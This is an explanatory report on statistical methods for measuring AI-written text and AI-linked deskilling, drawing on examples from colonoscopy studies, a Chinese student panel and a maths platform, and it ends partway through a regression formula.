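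The apparent fall of more than half in AI writing on government sites since late 2024 is a difference of about four pages. Only five of the 669 pages were flagged, so plausible values for the flagged share range from about 0.2% to 1.7%. At the false positive rate for .com pages, 1.07%, about seven of the 669 pages would be flagged by mistake. That is more than the total flagged, so the estimated share of AI writing would be negative. Government pages from 2021 and 2022 give a false positive rate of about 0.3%, but that is based on only about five flagged pages.

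### Why the correction may drift

The false positive rate from 2021 may no longer apply. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, a detector may flag more of what they write themselves. If the rate on .com pages has risen to 3%, the estimate for early 2026 would fall from 9.3% to 7.3%. Researchers can't check this with new web pages because they don't know whether a person or an AI wrote them. They could test the detector every year on essays that students wrote by hand in supervised exams.

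Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it depends on the model, the kind of text and the prompt. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in June 2026. The detectors caught almost all the text that leading models wrote from a short, simple prompt, but they missed between 10% and 18% of passages when the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages in which Google's Gemini imitated an author. These tests used passages of about 500 words written entirely by AI, so they don't show how well Open Pangram handles web pages that a person and a chatbot wrote together.

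If a detector becomes less sensitive, AI use can appear to fall even when it hasn't. If 12% of pages are AI-written and the false positive rate is 1.07%, a detector with 90% sensitivity will flag 11.7% of pages. If new models are harder to detect and sensitivity drops to 70%, it will flag 9.3%. The same problem could affect Graphite's finding that AI articles have levelled off. The plateau may be real, or AI writing may have kept growing while the detectors missed more of it.

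Updating the detector doesn't fully solve this. Epoch AI warns that companies can change their detectors without notice, so results from two different years may come from different versions. An open model such as Open Pangram can stay the same, but it may be worse at recognising the output of newer chatbots. A researcher could keep using the old version, rerun the whole archive through each new version and report both series.

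The features that distinguish AI-written text are already changing. Pew counted words that AI tends to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency fell from 28 per 10,000 words in late 2025 to 26 in early 2026, while em dashes became more common and an AI detector flagged a growing share of pages. Anyone tracking AI writing by those words alone would have concluded that it was declining.

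### Comparing words with a projection

Word frequencies can still help measure AI use if researchers choose the words systematically and compare their frequencies with a baseline. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapts a method from studies that estimated the pandemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. It makes the same comparison for word frequencies in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. The method requires no AI detector and no examples of AI writing.

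The study extended each word's trend from 2021 to 2022 to estimate how many abstracts would have contained it in 2024 without chatbots. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its projection, which suggests that AI was used to write at least 5.2% of them. The pandemic had also made some words more common, but almost all of them were about its subject matter, such as "respiratory", whereas the words that became more common in 2024 were mostly stylistic.

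Combining words raises the estimate, because an abstract that lacks one may contain another. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 13.6 percentage points with a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 points with a separate set of ten common ones, so they concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The true figure could be much higher, since some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the words. The estimate was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, but this difference is hard to interpret because native English speakers may be better at spotting and deleting words that chatbots overuse.

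*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) updated the method to get closer to the true figure. Its formula is the same as the correction for detector error. A marker word works like a crude detector: the share of human-written texts that would contain it is the false positive rate, and the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it is the sensitivity. By December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against a projection of 33%. Nobody knows the sensitivity, but it can't exceed 100%, so the share of AI-assisted abstracts was at least (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or 25%. If the set of marker words is large enough, nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one of them, so the sensitivity is close to 100% and the minimum should be close to the true share.

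Applied to about 1.2 million open-access papers, this gave much higher estimates:

| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The estimate for abstracts in 2024 is more than twice the earlier 13.5%. The two studies used different collections of papers, but Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and earlier ones of this type mainly to the method. Comparing the old figure for 2024 with the new one for 2025 would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth in AI use. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the older method to both years in its field and found a rise from 15.3% to 26.9%. Both figures are probably too low, but they can be compared with each other.

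The new method is sensitive to errors in the projection. In one version of the analysis, 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one marker word, and the estimated share of AI-assisted papers was 68%. That implies a projection that about 84% of papers would have contained a marker word without AI. If the words had become more popular among human writers and the right projection was 88%, the estimate would drop to (95 − 88) ÷ (100 − 88), or 58%. A simulation by Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it took the human word frequencies as known, so it didn't test the projection.

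The projection could be wrong in either direction. Writers may adopt a chatbot's vocabulary, or they may avoid words now associated with AI, and the error is likely to grow with each year after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are small compared with direct use of AI. They point out that their results broadly match surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI to help with writing.

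Word lists also go out of date. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. Some terms became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others kept rising. Choosing new words each year helps, but it also changes the measure, so researchers need to recalculate earlier years with the new list.

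The 89% is the share of papers in which AI changed enough text to leave a trace anywhere, not the share of text that AI wrote. Longer papers are therefore more likely to count. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested random 255-word passages instead, the share for December 2025 was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. The passage figures are probably more useful for studying whether scientific prose is becoming more alike, because a paper with one polished paragraph has had much less exposure to AI than one a chatbot drafted from start to finish.

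## Reading a single series over time

Often the only evidence is one quantity measured before and after AI arrived, with no unexposed group for comparison. The best-known study of AI and professional skill relies on this kind of evidence.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, it switched on automatically for some days and off for others.

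In procedures done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months or so before it arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

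The most serious objection is that the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from those 60 or over. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the procedure. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. It also lacks data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

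In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

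One of the paper's secondary results makes these objections harder to dismiss. Even on days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be due to chance, but detection would have dropped on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

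The size of the fall is also uncertain because so few doctors took part. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's change is well within the range of chance. With this number of patients, only a fall of about 4.5 points or more would have been statistically significant, so the estimate could be too large, as significant results from small trials often are.

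van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, accept the fall but suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination that the software doesn't help with. In their reply, the study's authors described it as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

Two other studies have since found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which doctors can record without waiting for laboratory results. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterwards. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) examined a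 Japanese hospital that installed AI in half its examination rooms, and found that detection in the other rooms held steady or improved over three years.

Neither study repeats the Polish one exactly. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The experienced doctors in their study also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. In Japan, three years of practice could have hidden a small loss.

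Public coverage still presents the Polish result as more certain than it is. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published two weeks after the Norwegian trial, said the Polish study shows "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities" and didn't mention the Norwegian trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls the Polish finding an early signal and lists existing trends, seasonal effects and changes in patients as other possible explanations.

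### Modelling a change of slope

Budzyń and colleagues compared two averages, so they couldn't tell whether detection had already been falling before the software arrived. Splitting their six months of data into monthly figures wouldn't have helped much, because with about 265 patients a month, chance alone would typically move the rate by nearly three percentage points. They would have needed several years of earlier records.

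With a longer record, researchers can use an interrupted time series. This method fits one line to the data from before a known date and lets the line change afterwards:

Y = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·D + b₃·(t − t₀)·D + error

Suppose a school has given the same unaided writing test every year since 2012, and its pupils started using chatbots in 2022.

- **Y** is the average score in a given year.
- **t** is the number of years since 2012, and **t₀** is the value of t when exposure began, here 10.
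- **b₀** is the level at the start, say 60 points.
- **b₁** is the yearly trend before AI, say a gain of 0.5 points.
- **D** is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards, so it switches on the next two terms.
- **b₂** is the sudden jump or drop in 2022, say −1 point.
- **b₃** is the change in the yearly trend, say −1.5 points. The new trend is b₁ + b₃, a loss of 1 point a year.
- **error** is whatever the lines don't explain, such as an unusually weak year group.

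By 2027 the score would have reached 67.5 on the old trend. The model gives 67.5 − 1 − (1.5 × 5), or 59. In general, the gap between the new line and the old trend is b₂ + b₃·(t − t₀). The sudden drop accounts for one point of the gap however long the school waits, while the change in slope accounts for 7.5 points by 2027 and adds 1.5 more each year. For a slow harm, b₂ may be close to zero, in which case a study that looks only for a sudden drop will miss the harm.

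Chatbots are known for using a lot of em dashes. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports how often they appear in the discussion sections of 69,632 medical papers on medRxiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The share of sections with at least one rose from 4.2% before ChatGPT's release to 11.6% after it. The second figure combines very different years, since the share stayed near 4% throughout 2023, reached 8% in 2024 and was 20% in 2025. The fitted model shows almost no trend before the release, no upward jump at the release and a large change of slope.

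The model can mislead if a change starts late. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) applied it to press releases from members of the US Congress. Em dashes were about 1% more common in 2023 than in 2022, and nearly all of the later rise came in 2025. But the model estimated that they suddenly became 24% less common when ChatGPT came out. It had to fit one steady growth rate to two nearly flat years and a steep one, so its line started too low.

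Researchers can check whether a change in trend depends on the chosen cut-off date by trying other dates. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of how many scientific papers have a single author, compares the trend in the four years before and after each of many possible cut-off years. It also repeats the analysis without the transition period. But someone who tries enough dates and shapes of change will eventually find one that fits, so Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, tell researchers to decide what kind of change they expect before they look.

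Measuring the change of slope also misses effects that come and go. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) tracked the language of 638,937 scientific preprints. Use of the word "delve" rose sharply after 2022 and then fell, so its estimated change of slope was not significant. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore also calculated how far each language feature was above or below its old trend, on average, during 2023 and 2024.

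### What else can bend the line

An interrupted time series assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI. Any other event around the time AI was introduced can break that assumption, as the end of Polish screening may have done and the pandemic did for school tests. Adding more data from the same series doesn't solve this. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which simulated learning losses from school closures, concluded that the method can work with few time points but performs poorly when there are several events or the trend is curved.

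A change in how data are recorded can also look like a change in what they measure. Czuma first searched PubMed and found no em dashes, because the database standardises punctuation. If it had started or stopped doing so in 2022, the series would have shown a sharp break unrelated to how people write. MedRxiv also converts papers to another format, so Czuma checked sections that authors are unlikely to polish with a chatbot, such as acknowledgements. Em dashes hardly increased there, which suggests that the conversion didn't cause the increase elsewhere. A hospital could run a similar check by tracking a result that AI shouldn't affect, such as how well patients had prepared for the procedure.

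Another useful check is to repeat the analysis with a false date for AI's arrival. Czuma split the papers from before ChatGPT at June 2021 and found a difference of only 0.13 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

This check can weaken a result that looks convincing. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined whether changes to a set of web pages had brought them more visitors from ChatGPT. The usual analysis found a sudden rise of 82%, with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a jump this large would be very unlikely if the changes had no effect. But the series had only 26 weeks of erratic data from before the changes. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the changes had been made at each possible date in those weeks, some dates produced jumps about as large. Comparing the real jump with these gave a p-value of 0.16, so they called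 the effect suggestive.

Part of the problem may be autocorrelation, which means that errors close together in time resemble each other. If a weak year group pulls down a school's results one year, some of the same pupils may pull them down the next. Three poor years in a row are then weaker evidence of a decline than they seem. A standard regression treats the three years as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. If half of each year's error carries over to the next, the true uncertainty in a long series is about 1.7 times the regression's estimate.

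Statisticians have corrections for this. Hubarava and Ineichen used the Newey–West correction, which widens the margins of error to allow for similar errors in nearby months, in their case up to six months apart. Such corrections are less reliable when a series has only eight or ten points, too few to estimate well how strongly the errors are related.

### How long detection takes

Even with a perfect instrument and no competing events, a slow loss takes time to stand out from ordinary variation. Analysts can calculate this delay before collecting data.

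Suppose a test score is stable before AI and then falls by one point a year. Ordinary variation between years has a standard deviation of two points, so about a third of years will be more than two points off the trend. The uncertainty in the estimated slope after T annual rounds, called its standard error, is:

2 ÷ √(T(T² − 1)/12)

The part under the square root is the sum of the rounds' squared distances from the middle of the period. Rounds far from the middle give more information about the slope, so each extra year adds more information than the last. With eight rounds the sum is 42, and the standard error is 2 ÷ √42, or 0.31 points a year.

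Researchers usually set the test so that it wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when there is none. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the true slope must then be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With eight rounds, that is 0.86 points a year, so the test has more than an 80% chance of detecting a loss of one point a year. With seven rounds, it is 1.06 points a year, so the chance of detecting that loss is below 80%.

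This assumes researchers know the earlier trend was flat. If they have to estimate it from the same number of rounds before AI, both slopes are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single slope.

| Annual rounds after AI | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detection if the earlier trend is known to be flat | Chance of detection if both slopes are estimated |
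|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 20% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 55% | 32% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 90% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.22 | over 99% | 89% |

Researchers therefore need about eight rounds in the first case, and about ten on each side in the second. People lose seven points between the first round and the eighth. The round counts are slightly too low, because they are calculated as if the amount of ordinary variation were known.

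Knowing the average before AI, as well as the trend, can shorten the wait considerably. If researchers can also assume there was no sudden jump, four rounds give a 78% chance of detection. If a larger or more consistent test halved the standard deviation to one point, five rounds would be enough even without knowing the earlier average.

Even with a long record from before a change, detecting its effect requires waiting for data from after it. *Design, implementation, and evaluation of a knowledge translation intervention*, the plan for a Canadian programme to increase organ donation, assumed 24 half-yearly figures from before the programme and six from after it. With moderate autocorrelation, that gave an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5.6% a year in Quebec. In the Atlantic Provinces, which have far fewer people, the change would have to be 14% a year for the same chance of detection.

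Measuring more often also helps, but less than one might expect. This table shows what it takes to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the same loss, if the earlier trend is flat and each round has its own separate error of two points:

| Time between rounds | Rounds needed | Years from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 4 | 9 |
| One year | 8 | 7 |
| Three months | 19 | 4.5 |
| One month | 38 | 3.1 |

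Monthly testing requires almost five times as many rounds as yearly testing and still takes more than three years. Testing every three years takes only two years longer than testing yearly, but a single faulty round would then distort the result much more.

Even these gains disappear if the errors aren't independent. A weak year group is weak in every month of that year, so testing it twelve times only measures the same weakness more precisely. Suppose three quarters of the yearly variance comes from factors that affect the whole year, and one quarter from chance in who was tested. Four tests a year would reduce the standard deviation of the yearly average from 2 to about 1.8, and researchers would still need seven years of data. Frequent testing also adds seasonal variation, and pupils who keep taking the same test get better at it.

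### Alarms that add up small shortfalls

A school or hospital that monitors something every year wants to detect a decline without waiting for a study to finish. A slow decline may go on for years before any single result is low enough to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect it sooner by adding up the small shortfalls.

The same test has a baseline of 100 and a standard deviation of two. Each year, the school subtracts the score from 100, subtracts one more point to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the school resets it to zero so that earlier good years can't cancel out a later decline. The alarm sounds when the total passes 8.

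| Year | Score | Shortfall from 100 | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 95 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 96 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 93 | 7 | 6 | 15 |

The alarm sounds in year 5. An alarm triggered only by a single score more than three standard deviations below the baseline (under 94) would have sounded in year 6.

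The threshold affects how often the school gets a false alarm. If it were 4 instead of 8, the alarm would have come in year 4, but a school with no decline would get a false alarm about once every 39 rounds on average. That average rises to about 340 rounds with a threshold of 8 and about 940 with a threshold of 10, which would delay the real alarm to year 6. With a threshold of 4, a school that tests once a year may find one false alarm in 39 years acceptable, but a hospital that checks monthly would get one about every three years.

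These rates assume that the baseline is correct. If the school's true average was 99 all along, the threshold of 8 would produce a false alarm about every 27 rounds instead of every 340. Autocorrelation would also make false alarms more frequent. If scores were already falling before AI, the school should measure shortfalls from the projected trend, because otherwise the alarm will eventually sound whatever effect AI has. An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a decline, so the school would still need to investigate.

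False alarms become more likely when an organisation watches many indicators at once. If it tests 20 unrelated indicators at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance that at least one will appear to have changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each indicator at the 0.25% level, which requires much stronger evidence. In the annual example, this raises the number of rounds needed from eight to nine. One extra year seems reasonable for watching 20 skills instead of one, although people will have lost another point by then.

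Hubarava and Ineichen tested dozens of features of writing and used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of reported findings that are false below a chosen level, such as 5%. The procedure suits a search for features worth studying further. A regulator that might withdraw a product because of one indicator would probably want the stricter rule. No correction helps if someone tracks 50 indicators and reports only the three that got worse.

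### What a null result excludes

A study that finds no significant decline may have had little chance of detecting one. After four annual rounds, the school in the example would miss a one-point annual loss four times out of five. Even if its scores looked flat, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 1.75 points a year to a gain of 1.75. The school could rule out a faster decline, but not one of 1.5 points a year, which would add up to 15 points over a decade.

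The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is more informative, but it doesn't rule out a loss large enough to matter. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The six-point fall in the Polish study is just outside that range, but that study's interval started at 1.6 points, so a true fall of three points would fit both. The comparison is rough because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps of a certain size. Still, the studies are less contradictory than they seem from the fact that only one found deskilling.

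A claim that there is no harm also needs a criterion set in advance. Czuma's criterion treated a change of less than two percentage points as trivial, and the study could reliably detect a change of about half a point. A hospital could likewise decide to rule out a two-point fall from a detection rate of 28%. To have an 80% chance of doing so if the rate had not changed, it would need about 7,900 procedures both before and after AI, even ignoring differences between doctors, compared with the 1,753 and 1,521 in the Norwegian trial.

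Even a precise before-and-after comparison can miss a harm, because it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors had about the same detection rate after using AI as before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that AI erodes skills. But the later procedures took place an average of about 17 months after the earlier ones, so AI could have kept the doctors from improving as they normally would have. To rule that out, the trial would have needed a comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI for the same 17 months.

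## Comparing more and less exposed people and tasks

Suppose the Norwegian colonoscopy trial had included a comparison group. With made-up detection rates, all measured without AI, the results might have been:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who used AI in between | 28% | 27% | −1 |
| Doctors who never used AI | 28% | 31% | +3 |
| Difference | 0 | −4 | −4 |

If the doctors who used AI would otherwise have improved as much as their colleagues, AI lowered their rate by four percentage points: (27 − 28) − (31 − 28) = −4. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The top row alone shows a drop of only one point because it leaves out the colleagues' improvement. The groups don't have to start at the same level, so the answer would be the same if the comparison doctors had gone from 35% to 38%.

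The calculation depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the AI users without it, so researchers check whether the groups moved together before AI was adopted. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but something else could still affect only one group just as it adopts AI, such as a sudden rise in its number of patients. Similar starting levels also help, because when groups start far apart, whether their trends are parallel can depend on how change is measured. If one group goes from 20 to 22 and another from 40 to 44, both rise by 10%, but the first rises by 2 points and the second by 4, so the researcher has to decide which measure matters.

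### When people start at different times

People rarely all start using AI on the same day. To deal with this, researchers have often used a fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β·Dᵢₜ + error

Here Yᵢₜ is the score of person i in month t, αᵢ is that person's usual level, and γₜ is whatever raised or lowered everyone's scores that month. Dᵢₜ is 0 until the person starts using AI and 1 from then on, so β should be the average effect of using it.

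If the effect grows with time, β can be badly wrong. Suppose two classes would score 100 every year without AI. Each loses 10 points in its first year of use and another 10 in its second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class that starts in year 2 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Class that starts in year 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early class's average score falls by 10 points and the late class's doesn't change, which correctly gives an effect of −10. Between years 2 and 3, the late class's score falls by 10, but so does the early class's, because its loss is still growing, so the comparison gives zero. The regression averages these two estimates to get −5, although the average loss across the three class-years with AI is 13.3 points. If the early class had lost another 30 points in year 3 instead of another 10, the regression estimate would be +5, as if AI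 had raised scores.

This is a particular problem for slow harms, which grow with time by definition. The solution is to compare each group of starters only with people who have not started. For students who start in month g, the effect in a later month t is

effect(g, t) = average change from month g − 1 to month t among those students − average change over the same months among students who never start

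Researchers calculate this for every starting month and then average the results, for example over everyone who has used AI for six months.

### The Chinese student panel

Strömberg and colleagues used this method, developed by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, in a county of more than a million people in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students at nine secondary schools when they had first used generative AI, and the researchers matched the answers to their marks in monthly closed-book exams. The survey covered about 90% of the county's secondary students, and about 80% of those surveyed said they had started using AI.

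Not all 26,811 students have 30 months of data, because the bureau had marks only from each student's current school. It had three school years of marks for the roughly 8,500 students in grades 9 and 12, two for those in grades 8 and 11, and one for the rest.

About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. (These percentages are relative to the average among students not yet using AI.) The losses in the high-school and college entrance exams reached 24% and 18%, but only among students who had used AI for at least two years.

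Most students seem to have let AI do their homework. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on assignments did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same amount of time. At Middlebury, by contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read and search for information.

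In the ten months before they started using AI, future users' exam scores moved in step with those of never-users and differed by only about 0.2%, so the pre-trends look good. The two groups also had similar family incomes and home backgrounds. The choice of method affected the estimated average loss over all months of use, as the example of the two classes would suggest. The estimate was 10.4% with an ordinary fixed-effects regression and 13.5% with the newer method. Both methods gave a loss of 20% six to ten months after starting.

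AI use might also affect classmates who don't use it. Teachers may set easier exams when much of the class is struggling, or users with free evenings may distract their friends. The researchers tested whether never-users' scores changed as more of their classmates took up AI. A change from no users in a class to all users was associated with a 1.1-point fall in never-users' scores (95% interval −3.3 to +1.1). The interval was wider for whole year groups within a school (−5.6 to +3.8). County-wide exams, in which every school uses the same questions, showed a loss of about 23%, so easier exams in some classes don't explain the result.

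### How reliable the start dates are

The start dates come from students' memories, and nobody checked whether students had looked up their registration dates as instructed. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if the reported dates were too late, scores would have begun to fall before those dates, which didn't happen. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower but wouldn't change its final size.

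Errors are harder to dismiss when people infer the date they started using AI from the decline itself. A student who knows her marks began to slip in March may decide she must have started using AI around then. Her scores would then be flat before the reported date and fall after it, whatever caused the fall.

Such circular dating can mislead. One study dated each scientist's adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Outcome-Triggered Treatment Timing and Spurious Event-Study Dynamics*, point out that the detector is more likely to flag a scientist in months when they submit more papers. If it wrongly flags 5% of abstracts, for example, a month with one paper has a 5% chance of a false flag, and a month with four has about a 19% chance. Adoption then seems to coincide with a burst of productivity even if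 the flags are unrelated to who used AI.

Faulty memories can't explain the whole gap between the Chinese users and non-users. Among students who took the college entrance exam in 2025, the two groups had almost identical scores on the 2022 high-school entrance exam, but the users were behind by 2025. Errors in the dates students remembered would affect estimates of when the loss happened and how it grew.

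The earliest reported start dates are the strangest, because one group said they started in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was banned in mainland China anyway. Doubao, one of the most popular tools among the county's students by 2025, came out only in August 2023. Yet the estimated loss after five months of use was largest for the earliest starters, at around 25% in early 2023, and fell to about 16% by June 2025. Some students may have meant older homework apps, but it is hard to see why weaker tools would have done the most damage.

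The penalty also faded within the October 2022 group, so differences between earlier and later starters don't fully explain why it faded. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers may have adapted. If so, the loss in monthly exams doesn't keep building up. It grows for about six months, levels off and then partly recovers.

### The students who never used AI

By mid-2025 only about one student in five had never used AI, and these students had chosen not to. They make a better comparison group when matched with users who have similar family backgrounds and earlier marks, but they may still have had stricter parents or been less likely to run into trouble at home.

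*A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a World Bank blog post by the economist Gabriel Demombynes, makes the main published objection to the study. In parts of China, many parents move away for work, and their children's results often drop sharply. If some of those children also turned to AI, the study would attribute to AI a drop caused by their parents' absence.

The paper answers that drops this large hardly ever happen without AI. Only five non-users lost more than 20% over six months, even though most students were non-users in 2022 and 2023. The World Bank post accepts that other shocks can't explain the whole result, but says the true effect could be somewhat smaller. The paper's answer is a good one, although it relies on non-users' marks being surprisingly stable. Among thousands of teenagers, one would expect illness, family trouble or video games to cause drops this large in more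 than five.

It is also puzzling that the largest losses, averaging 27%, were in social science subjects such as politics and geography. About 66% of students said they used AI for maths and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% did for each of the other subjects. Since about 80% of students used AI, at most half of the users used it for geography. If the rest lost nothing in that subject, a 27% average would mean that those who did use it for geography lost more than half their marks.

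It seems more likely that users got worse even in subjects they studied without AI. Relying on a chatbot for maths might make students less willing to work at anything, but losing interest in school could also lead them both to use AI and to do worse in every subject. Heavier users lost more (30% for those who used AI at least five hours a week, and 5% for those who used it an hour or less), which fits both explanations.

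### An effect of 1.4 standard deviations

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The figure of 1.4 is this high partly because the researchers averaged marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between students than marks in any one subject, so the same loss amounts to more standard deviations. In maths alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations.

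That is still far larger than most effects in education. For comparison, the World Bank post cites a gain of 0.31 from AI tutoring in Nigeria. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomized trial with 2,379 American undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37.

Strömberg and colleagues note that their result resembles the 17% fall that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. But the percentage fall in an average mark depends on how hard the test is and how generously teachers mark it. In standard deviations, the Turkish effect was 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in maths.

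The time students saved also seems too small to explain the loss by itself. They spent two to three hours less on homework each week, which is only 5% to 6% of their total study time. The researchers think that homework may teach more per hour than other study, and that students who outsourced their weekend homework probably outsourced other work too.

### How many students are behind the two-year estimate

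The entrance-exam result is the study's main evidence of a slow harm, but it is less secure than the monthly-exam result. The average loss across all users was only 5% to 7%, which the paper attributes to many students having started using AI recently. Use rose sharply in September 2024 and January 2025, and the entrance exams cover several years of material, most of which these students had learned without AI.

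This is plausible, but each student took the final entrance exam only once, in June 2025. The study compared students who had started at different times rather than tracking each student's entrance-exam scores over two years, so any other difference between early and late starters could look like an effect of longer use. The researchers also had to use a monthly exam as the "before" score, so they couldn't check how entrance-exam scores were trending before use began. In the regular exams that June, the loss levelled off after about six months of use, which suggests that early starters weren't simply weaker students by then.

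The paper doesn't report how many students had used AI for two years, but its averages give a rough upper limit. About 78% of the 8,341 students who took an entrance exam in 2025 were users. If the two-year group lost 24% on the high-school exam and all users lost 7% on average, the group was at most 7 ÷ 24, or 29%, of users, assuming that AI didn't raise anyone's score. That is about 900 students, and the same calculation for the college exam gives about 1,300.

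The real numbers are probably much smaller, because more recent users lost something too and few students used AI in 2023. Everyone in the two-year group reported starting by June 2023, before Doubao came out, so the estimate relies entirely on the least believable start dates.

If 78% of exam takers scored 7% lower, the county's average entrance-exam score should have fallen by about 5%. The province sets and marks these exams, so researchers could look for that drop without any start dates by comparing the county's results since 2022 with those of counties where fewer students use AI.

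### Comparing tasks instead of people

Rismanchian and colleagues avoided relying on start dates by comparing tasks. On the maths platform ALEKS, a student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems take more effort because the student has to upload a screenshot and then redraw the graph with the platform's own tools, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. If students use AI to save time, they should speed up on word problems but not on graph problems.

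The study covers 3.2 million attempts between 2015 and 2025. Its regression is:

Yⱼq = δⱼ + τq + β·(Sⱼ × Tq) + error

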